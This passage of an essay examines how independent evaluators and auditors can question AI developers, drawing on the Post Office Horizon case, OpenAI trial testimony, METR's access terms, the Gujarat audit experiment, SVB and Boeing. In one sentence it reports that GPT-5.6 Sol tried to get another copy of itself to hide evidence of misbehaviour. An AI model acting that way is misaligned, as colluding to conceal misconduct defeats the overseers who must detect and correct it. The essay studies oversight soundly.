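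The judge reasoned that if a proper investigation had produced a report, the Post Office could and should have shown it to the witness in court. In a passage reproduced in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, he wrote that the investigation appeared to have been "nothing more than Fujitsu asserting" that its equipment was fine. Cross-examination exposed a weakness in the Post Office's own case, because it had no record to support the claim it put to the witness.

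The second trial, in 2019, examined Horizon itself. Both sides agreed on 15 questions in advance, and Fraser lists them. One was how far Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls. Another was whether the Post Office or Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data, whether they could do it without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and whether they could do it without consent. Others were whether Horizon kept a log of such changes and how often anyone had made them. These questions were much harder to evade than "is Horizon secure?" An AI auditor could adapt them almost word for word to ask who can switch off a safety filter.

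The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, but disclosure gave the claimants' expert access to them. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team, testified that staff could change branch data remotely. A Fujitsu manager had disputed this in a written statement, but later had to correct the statement.

The lawyers also had much more time than legislators get. In his closing speech, transcribed in Opus 2 International's *Horizons Issues* (2019), a barrister said that he had been given four days for cross-examination and would have liked more, while his opponent had taken three. Technical experts normally testify almost immediately after the other witnesses, but a delay in this trial gave them almost 11 weeks to consider whether the earlier answers affected their conclusions. AI reviewers could plan a similar interval by holding staff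 interviews well before they finish their technical analysis.

Fraser ruled in the subpostmasters' favour in December 2019. He found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects, that its original version had not been robust, and that Fujitsu could change branch data without the subpostmaster knowing. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that parties need a realistic case and carefully prepared evidence from experts and other witnesses. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's.

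### Sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety approvals

In the spring of 2026, a federal court in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The case was mainly about OpenAI's structure and money, but several former insiders testified about how OpenAI had approved new models.

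The most specific account came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a sworn video deposition recorded before the trial. She testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the company's deployment safety board. Peters (2026) reported her testimony in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, an article for The Verge.

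Her testimony is evidence of what she understood, and the lawyer's question began "As you understand it". An auditor could test it by asking the legal department for any advice it gave and the safety board for a list of the models it reviewed. If the department gave no such advice, the auditor would still need to find out whether Altman had lied or misunderstood.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company launched test versions of ChatGPT in India through its partnership with Microsoft without initial approval from the safety process or the board. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported that she considered this a sign that OpenAI wasn't following its own procedures. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the release of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning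 signs that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

OpenAI's lawyers then got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. This was effective because it made Musk look like an unlikely advocate for safety. It didn't affect her evidence about India, since OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still have skipped an approval.

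Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was mainly meant to damage a competitor of xAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, and Axios reported that they drew on testimony from former OpenAI figures and criticism from earlier in his career. A chief executive's general truthfulness may reasonably matter to a jury, but an auditor needs to know whether a particular model went through a particular review.

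Even news reports of sworn testimony need checking against the transcript. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* attributed the chaos to Altman, and quoted her complaint about "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The fuller quotation makes it more likely that she meant Altman.

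### Documents or questions

Misra's trial can be roughly compared with the 2019 case. Both included cross-examination about Horizon, but only the 2019 claimants had large numbers of Fujitsu's error records. They also had a former Fujitsu employee, a better-funded legal team and a judge who had already spent months on the dispute, so the records don't explain the whole difference. But disclosure probably accounted for most of the gain, because it is hard to see how questioning alone could have established that specific bugs had affected specific accounts.

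Questioning showed, as the documents couldn't, that the Post Office had no real investigation to support its claim about Mrs Stubbs. A file search would have shown only that there was no record of one, which somebody could have explained away. Roll's evidence also gave the lawyers a reason to challenge Fujitsu's account of remote access, and Fujitsu's witnesses had to answer for what they had written.

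In the experiments, by contrast, the questioners usually had no independent record to put to the witness, and people abandoned true answers as well as false ones. When there is a log to check, an engineer whose answer was right can point to it for support, while one who was lying or mistaken has to explain the contradiction. An AI auditor who can negotiate for only one thing should therefore ask for the records rather than the right to cross-examine.

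## When the questioner depends on the company

An auditor who wants an AI company's records usually has to ask the company for them, and the company can refuse. The company often also chooses the auditor, decides how long the work lasts and reads the report before the public does, and it sometimes pays for the audit. An auditor who hopes to be invited back may ask easier questions, perhaps without noticing, and outsiders are unlikely to find out.

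### How dependence affects the questions

The company's influence starts with its choice of evaluator. In September 2026, Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Accenture is much too large to need Anthropic's fees, but if its evaluators expose a serious fault in a model, their colleagues will find that model harder to sell.

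Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day the companies announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators embedded in AI companies should have no other significant commercial business with those companies and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears not to meet the first condition unless its other work with Anthropic is minor.

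METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and some free computing power. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says these arrangements encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

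Companies also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

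Short deadlines are especially bad for questioning because the most useful questions are often follow-ups. Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure only after METR asked for details and the company investigated. That review lasted more than nine weeks, and an evaluator with four days would probably have had to accept the first answer.

A company can also make its staff afraid to talk. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, whatever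 the reason for the dismissals.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Without such laws, an evaluator who objects to a company's terms can decline the work, but then nobody might do it.

### The terms METR accepted

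METR publishes more about its agreements than most evaluators do, so it's possible to compare what three of them allowed.

| METR's work | What the company could do before publication | What happened, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Review the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Review of Anthropic's case on automated research, 2026 | Redact sensitive information, or veto publication altogether | Anthropic redacted nothing |
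| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Withhold approval, which had to come from its communications and legal teams | METR didn't change its conclusions, takeaways or tone |

For the 2025 pilot and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR had an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential information but not approve or reject conclusions about safety. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

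Anthropic's veto in 2026 was broader, which METR attributed to the two organisations still piloting the process. METR said it wanted to move towards agreements that let a company request redactions but not block a whole review. In the meantime, it had permission to tell people the review was under way, which gave some protection against a silent veto.

Suppose an evaluator completes ten reviews, four of them very critical, and companies block publication of two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, of which 25% are very critical, although the true figure is 40%. If the evaluator had announced all ten at the start, readers would at least know two were missing and could ask why.

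METR says these terms didn't alter its conclusions, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic let METR publish a review saying that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its main claim, although it could have vetoed the review. But a company would be most tempted to use a veto if an evaluator concluded that its model was too dangerous to release. None of the three cases tested that, because METR's overall conclusion was reassuring in each.

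Readers also can't learn from METR's statement what METR would have asked if it hadn't needed the company's cooperation. A redaction can be marked, and a deleted paragraph survives in an earlier draft, but a question nobody asked usually leaves no record. The evaluators may not even know they avoided it, because someone who expects a request for training data to cause an argument may sincerely decide that the request isn't worth the time.

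Evaluators could make this easier to check by writing down their questions before they negotiate access and giving the list to a third party. They could later publish it, with sensitive details removed, and mark which questions they asked, which they dropped and which the company refused to answer. A second list from somebody who needs nothing from the company would also help.

### What cooperation has produced

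The best argument for accepting such terms is that voluntary access has produced evidence a hostile outsider would probably never have seen. For example, Anthropic acknowledged training pressure during the pilot, and it also gave METR sample data from its alignment tests.

OpenAI told METR about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company. In some, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. An ordinary user couldn't have found this out. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because this suggested the company would also notice worse behaviour. By contrast, the European Commission can legally demand answers about incidents, but the public hasn't been able to read any answers so far.

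METR argues that developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and that checking a report for accidental leaks is reasonable. It also thinks evaluators can try new methods more easily outside a formal oversight relationship. Both points seem right, but they justify only a limited review. A company can protect its secrets by removing specific details, without needing a veto over the evaluator's conclusions.

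Cooperation also lets the company choose what evaluators examine. A developer with excellent monitoring and poor security may invite them to examine only its monitoring. Everything they publish could be accurate and still give readers too favourable an impression of the company.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that dependence changes what auditors report comes from factories. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit annual environmental audits. Under the original system, many hired and paid a private audit firm. An auditor could lose its licence for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't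 taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a two-year trial with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
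- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without saying in advance which ones.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took unannounced readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could see how honest the ordinary auditors were.

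Auditors under the old system weren't very honest. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% or 6% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants where the new rules applied, so the reform can't have worked only by bringing in more honest auditors.

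The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could have their electricity cut off. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on honesty, because a few very dirty plants under the old system contributed to the estimate. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

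Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can look for a lenient one. Repeat measurements do little to deter lenient audits if a reputation for leniency brings auditors more business. Random assignment won't produce good audits if the fee is too low to pay for them.

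### How far the result applies to AI

In the Gujarat experiment, the same firms behaved differently when their terms changed, which makes it hard to argue that good people will do good work under any terms. The experiment also shows that rotation and the threat of losing a licence can fail if the client still chooses and pays the firm. It isn't evidence that AI evaluators falsify results, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on them.

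Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors wanted to be paid again, whereas a group such as METR mainly wants to be given access again. Central funding would do little to reduce such a group's dependence on the developer, because the developer would still decide who gets access.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than AI safety. Each pollutant had a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, and repeat readings were typically taken ten days after the originals. A second team could rerun an AI capability test in much the same way. The team would have more trouble judging whether an interviewer had pressed an engineer hard enough, though it could interview the engineer again and compare the answers.

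Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and each would need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where learning about a client is expensive. They also caution that their results may not apply elsewhere, and might weaken over time if the people doing the rechecks colluded with the auditors.

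The most important difference may be whether anyone can enforce changes after the audit. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and could punish polluters. An honest report on an AI model may have much less effect if no one who reads it can make the company act.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it.

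The White House accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reported that questions about funding, access and reporting were still open. The pledge's wording would allow a company to choose a friendly auditor and give it only a week to do the assessment.

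Anthropic has since gone well beyond this minimum with METR. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

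Anthropic also gave up its right to block METR's assessments, a change METR had requested only months earlier. Anthropic can still have narrow categories of information removed, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. Removing architectural details could matter, because a model's architecture may affect whether it can reason without writing its reasoning down. But METR can tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal.

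Other evaluators have weaker terms. UA.News describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need it. When "independent evaluators" are said to have examined a model, it therefore matters which tier they were in.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't remove them.

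OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look at whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI says the assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

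Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems a fair reading of OpenAI's description. Evaluators who get access project by project can investigate the subjects in the contract, but they are less likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to include. OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the White House accord, which were less demanding than Altman's promise.

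Embedding evaluators in a company gives them much better information, but it may also make them more sympathetic to the people they evaluate. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they become deeply involved in a client's interests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Repeatable tests help here because a less involved team can rerun them.

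### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

Anthropic says money for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It planned to pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, while METR was expected to use its own funds. A pool would be better than direct payment, but the Gujarat researchers' reasoning suggests it wouldn't achieve much if each company still picked its evaluator.

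Governments have usually supervised auditors but let clients choose them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, but the companies went on hiring those auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Two years later, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any say.

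Full random assignment would be difficult while there are so few qualified evaluators. A more practical version would keep an embedded evaluator who knows the company well at each developer, and add a second team that the developer doesn't choose. An independent body could select that team at random and pay it from a levy on all large developers. The second team would recheck a random fifth of the embedded evaluator's findings, which might mean rerunning a test, reading the original records or interviewing somebody again.

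Having a second team recheck a fifth of the first team's work is enough to deter the first team from going easy on the company. If the first team had been lenient in ten places, and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, there would be an 89% chance that the second team would check at least one of them. The second team could also write its own questions before seeing the first team's, which would give readers some idea of what the first team had failed to ask.

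This would work only if the second team had a right to enter. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could refuse a team it disliked or end the arrangement after a bad report. Until a law prevents that, contracts could at least require the developer to give several months' notice before withdrawing access, and allow the evaluators to publish their findings so far.

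## Deference to rank, expertise and national custom

An auditor whom the developer didn't choose and can't dismiss may still ask weak questions out of deference. Deference means accepting a statement because of the speaker's rank, expertise or relationship to the questioner rather than the evidence. It can happen without anyone paying or threatening the questioner, and it can feel like ordinary politeness.

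### How a question gets lost

Suppose a junior auditor suspects that one of the invented developer's business partners is using the model without its biological weapons filter. The auditor plans to ask the head of research, "Does any customer have a version without the filter?" But the head of research is famous and in a hurry, so the auditor instead asks, "And the filter is pretty standard across your products?" The head of research replies, "We take a layered approach to deployment," which answers neither question. The auditor doesn't ask again, partly because doing so might sound like an accusation and partly because "layered" might be a technical term that any competent person would know, and later writes that management "described its approach to safeguards".

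The auditor softened the question, accepted a vague answer, dropped the follow-up and left the doubt out of the notes. That omission may do the most harm, because a colleague who read about the doubt could still have asked about it.

Deferring to an expert is often sensible, but an auditor can have good reason to question an engineer who is probably right. Suppose that when the two disagree about a model, the engineer is right nine times out of ten. Suppose also that a follow-up question takes an hour, and each missed error causes 100 hours of extra work later. Deferring then adds an average of ten hours of work per disagreement, so the auditor should ask.

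Audit standards deal with this through professional scepticism, the duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. A sceptical auditor has to find out what supports the engineer's answer, but doesn't have to assume that the engineer is lying.

### Junior auditors and senior managers

In an experiment published in 2013, Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield tested how rank affects questioning. According to *Research Insights*, a summary from the International Federation of Accountants, the participants were graduate students who had worked through at least one busy season in public accounting. They had to resolve discrepancies between a company's records and its customers' replies. An accounting professional played the company's controller, a senior finance manager, and the participants decided whether to ask for information the controller had that they might need.

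Of the participants who met a controller of about their own age and experience, 83% chose to ask questions face to face, compared with 35% of those who met an older, more experienced controller. In a third version, the older controller also tried to undermine participants by remarking on how simple the matter was, but this made no further difference. The participants who held back collected less evidence and reached worse conclusions.

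In the earlier example of 100 safety claims, if the questions exposed half of the false claims when asked, then asking them 35% of the time instead of 83% would raise the chance that a surviving claim was false from about 13% to 17%.

About half of the participants who didn't collect all the evidence described their work vaguely or inappropriately, so reviewers would have had trouble noticing from the files that anything was missing.

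The older controller differed from the participants in age, experience and knowledge, so the experiment can't show which of these discouraged them. The participants were also students, and the audit was invented. The result for intimidation is a little surprising and differs from other research. The DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada reports that clients who snap at auditors or belittle them can gradually reduce audit quality. Perhaps the age difference had already discouraged most of the people whom rudeness would have.

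A junior employee can have more doubts than anyone else in the room and still be the least willing to express them. In *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism*, an experiment with professional auditors, staff auditors were more sceptical than their seniors about whether the client was telling the truth.

### Supervisors who judge scepticism by its results

An auditor also has to consider how their boss will react. Most odd-looking entries in a company's accounts have innocent explanations, so a careful auditor will often spend extra hours on one, annoy the client and find nothing wrong.

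In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 audit seniors from two large international firms to act as supervisors and evaluate Sam, an invented junior colleague. Sam notices an inconsistency in a division's revenue, investigates it properly and goes over budget. Half of the seniors read that Sam discovers a significant misstatement, and the others read that the figures are correct. Sam's evidence and work are the same in both versions.

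On a scale from −5 to +5, where zero meant that Sam had met expectations, the average rating was 3.26 when Sam found a misstatement and 1.65 when Sam didn't. An earlier experiment with 96 seniors gave almost the same results, 3.18 and 1.69.

The researchers call the lower rating a penalty, but 1.65 is still above "met expectations". Sam gets less credit for finding nothing, which isn't quite a bad review. The lower rating could still matter a great deal if Sam is competing for a promotion with somebody who never goes over budget. Sam also can't know at the start whether the extra work will uncover a misstatement. If one investigation in ten does, the average rating for investigating would be about 1.8, so a junior auditor who expected a 2 for finishing on time would do better by ignoring the inconsistency.

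This habit is hard to change. In the original experiment, the difference persisted even when Sam consulted the supervisor more closely or the company's audit committee gave the audit team stronger support. In the later experiment, Brazel and colleagues added a note to the budget file explaining why the extra work had been necessary. The supervisors became more likely to regard the extra hours as a normal cost, but the gap between the ratings remained.

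AI evaluators could have the same problem. An evaluator who spends a week investigating a developer's surprising answer and finds an innocent explanation has provided some assurance but has nothing dramatic to report.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology companies, failed in March 2023. It had put a large share of its customers' deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day.

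The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been supervising it. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, published that spring, blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It also found that supervisors had failed to appreciate some of the bank's weaknesses and were slow to make the bank fix others.

Much of this resembles the auditor's conversation about the filter. From 2020 onwards, supervisors identified problems with how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they raised them only as advisory comments or spoken observations until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. When the bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a loss of deposits, supervisors and the bank both called the shortfall "operational", although it was a breach of regulations that called for immediate action. In 2021, supervisory staff told the bank to expect an enforcement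 agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it.

In November 2021, staff also found six serious weaknesses in the bank's liquidity management, but questioned whether they could reasonably change its rating so soon after it was rated satisfactory that July. They didn't downgrade it until August 2022.

Deference was only one possible cause, and the review contains evidence for several others.

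| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | Planned supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 | The team grew from about eight people to 20 in 2021, but the delays continued |
| Too little information | Supervisors didn't see interest rate risk as a major danger until late 2022, and a standard measure made the deposits look stable | They already knew about the liquidity weaknesses in 2021 |
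| Weak or unclear powers | Rule changes in 2019 delayed stricter requirements, and enforcement against a bank this large needed approval from the Fed's Board staff | Supervisors could have treated the failed liquidity tests as a breach |
| Caution or deference | Staff sought consensus, kept gathering evidence and dropped an action they expected policymakers not to support | Whether they were deferring to the bank or to their own superiors |

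The uncertainty in the last row matters because what staff described sounds more like fear of being overruled than respect for bankers. They told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required it. In a separate chapter, the Federal Reserve cited a 2009 report that the New York Fed had commissioned but never formally completed. That report listed "excessive risk aversion and deference" among supervisors' faults, particularly when banks were profitable.

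In September 2026, the Fed announced preliminary findings from Starling Advisory Group's new review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main problems by March 2022. It blamed unclear authority and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain. But it rejected the 2023 reviewers' view that changes made under Randal Quarles, a former head of supervision, had caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already objected to Starling's connections to Quarles, and the Fed hasn't released the full report.

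A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputed that supervisors had been timid, arguing that they were "plenty assertive" about compliance processes but not about the risks that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current head of supervision, made a similar point in October 2026. The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports her saying that none of the 54 formal matters raised with the bank since 2019 addressed its core financial risks.

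Bowman's claim seems to conflict with the 2023 review, which lists findings on liquidity and interest rate risk. She may mean that those findings concerned the bank's plans and models rather than the losses and unstable deposits themselves. If so, supervisors could send a bank dozens of demands and still avoid the most important question. An AI evaluator who asks for many small corrections to a risk report could make the same mistake.

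### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each plane led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes as a warning about self-certification, and a congressional investigation identified where the checks failed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to do part of its aircraft certification work. According to Business Jet Traveler, the investigators found that one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly and faulty sensor data. Boeing's design changes didn't adequately address the concerns, and the representative never passed them on to the FAA.

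Another representative agreed to let Boeing postpone repairing an alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed. The House Transportation Committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* quotes the agency's acting head as saying safety regulations didn't require the alert. But since it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to make sure it worked on every 737 MAX. The committee members described the episode as a failure of accountability, not a safety problem.

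In both cases, the FAA had given the job of questioning Boeing to Boeing employees. The agency couldn't follow up the 2016 concern because it didn't know about it, so the main failure in that case was a lack of information.

Deference fits another finding better. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The experts had studied the issue and reached a conclusion that the agency had the legal power to insist on. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that several career officials documented examples of this, and a draft survey of FAA staff was consistent with their accounts.

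Managers can have good reasons to overrule an expert, and these findings don't establish what each manager was thinking. Majority-party staff prepared the report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), so readers should look for the underlying documents. An agency can make such decisions easier to judge by requiring any manager who overrules a specialist to record the reason and what the company said beforehand.

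### Power distance and how to measure it

Some writers think people from certain countries are especially reluctant to question a superior. They often rely on power distance, a term the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used for how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept unequal power.

Hofstede measured it using surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries from the late 1960s and early 1970s. He combined three things:

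- the average answer, a, on how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom)
- the percentage, b, who described their own manager as autocratic or paternalistic
- the percentage, c, who preferred a manager who consulted staff before deciding

The index is 135 − 25a + b − c, where a is a country's average on the first question, b is the percentage of employees who have an autocratic or paternalistic manager, and c is the percentage who prefer a consultative one. A country with values of 2.5, 45 and 50 scores 67.5. Hofstede's published scores included 11 for Austria, 40 for the United States, 54 for Japan, 60 for South Korea, 68 for France and 104 for Malaysia.

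Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, argued in 2002 that a questionnaire given to employees of one company, IBM, can't reveal the culture of whole nations. IBM's staff were unusual in many countries, and the surveys are now more than 50 years old.

Even an accurate national average is a weak guide to how one person will behave. Suppose 60% of auditors in one country hesitate to contradict a manager, compared with 45% in another. If one auditor is picked at random from each country, there is a 49% chance that they behave the same way, and an 18% chance that only the auditor from the less deferential country hesitates. It would be better to find out how a particular evaluator behaves than to guess from their nationality.

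### Auditors and pilots in different countries

Studies of auditors have found national differences in scepticism, but not consistently. Endrawes, Leong and Matawie (2021), in *The moderating effect of culture*, gave a hypothetical audit to staff from three of the Big Four accounting firms in Egypt and Australia. The auditors estimated the risk of fraud and error and judged whether management's explanations were true. Their scepticism differed significantly between the countries "in some situations". *Professional scepticism of auditors* (2010), a thesis on 269 auditors from the same two countries, also found differences in some audit decisions but not others.

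Mixed results like these need careful reading. If researchers made 20 independent comparisons between two identical groups, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

Olof Bik drew a stronger conclusion, arguing that auditing rules are "culture-blind" and that people apply them differently in different countries (University of Groningen, 2010). But the largest differences were in how auditors shared knowledge and how closely the accountant in charge was involved. Both concern relations within the audit team, so they don't directly show whether auditors challenged their clients less.

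Schooling and workplace may also matter as much as nationality. Ying and Patel, in *Skeptical judgments and self-construal*, compared Chinese accounting students in Australia with Chinese students in China. Nationality alone can't explain differences between these groups, although students who choose to go abroad may already differ from those who stay.

Airline crews offer a closer comparison to questioning a superior, because a first officer may have seconds to tell a captain that something is wrong. In 2000, Ashleigh Merritt published a survey of about 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. The pilots' national power-distance scores correlated at 0.87 with Hofstede's, after Merritt allowed the questions to differ from his. National differences in attitudes therefore persisted despite the profession's highly standardised training. However, the survey measured what pilots said about authority,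 not how often they challenged a captain in the air.

American pilots soften their warnings too. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked US captains and first officers how they would get a colleague to change course in a dangerous situation. Captains tended to choose commands, while first officers tended to choose hints.

### Korean Air

In 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching Guam, killing more than 220 people. Malcolm Gladwell made the crash famous in *Outliers* (2008), where he argued that Korean habits of respect had discouraged the first officer and flight engineer from contradicting the captain directly.

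The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these two crew members failed to monitor and cross-check the captain effectively, but it also blamed the captain's handling of the approach. It listed his fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors, and criticised the FAA for the state of a ground-based warning system that might have alerted controllers.

Gladwell's critics accused him of stereotyping. The Korean-American blogger who writes *Ask a Korean!* argued in 2013 that Gladwell had quoted the cockpit recording selectively, and that people look for a cultural explanation much more readily when the pilots aren't Western.

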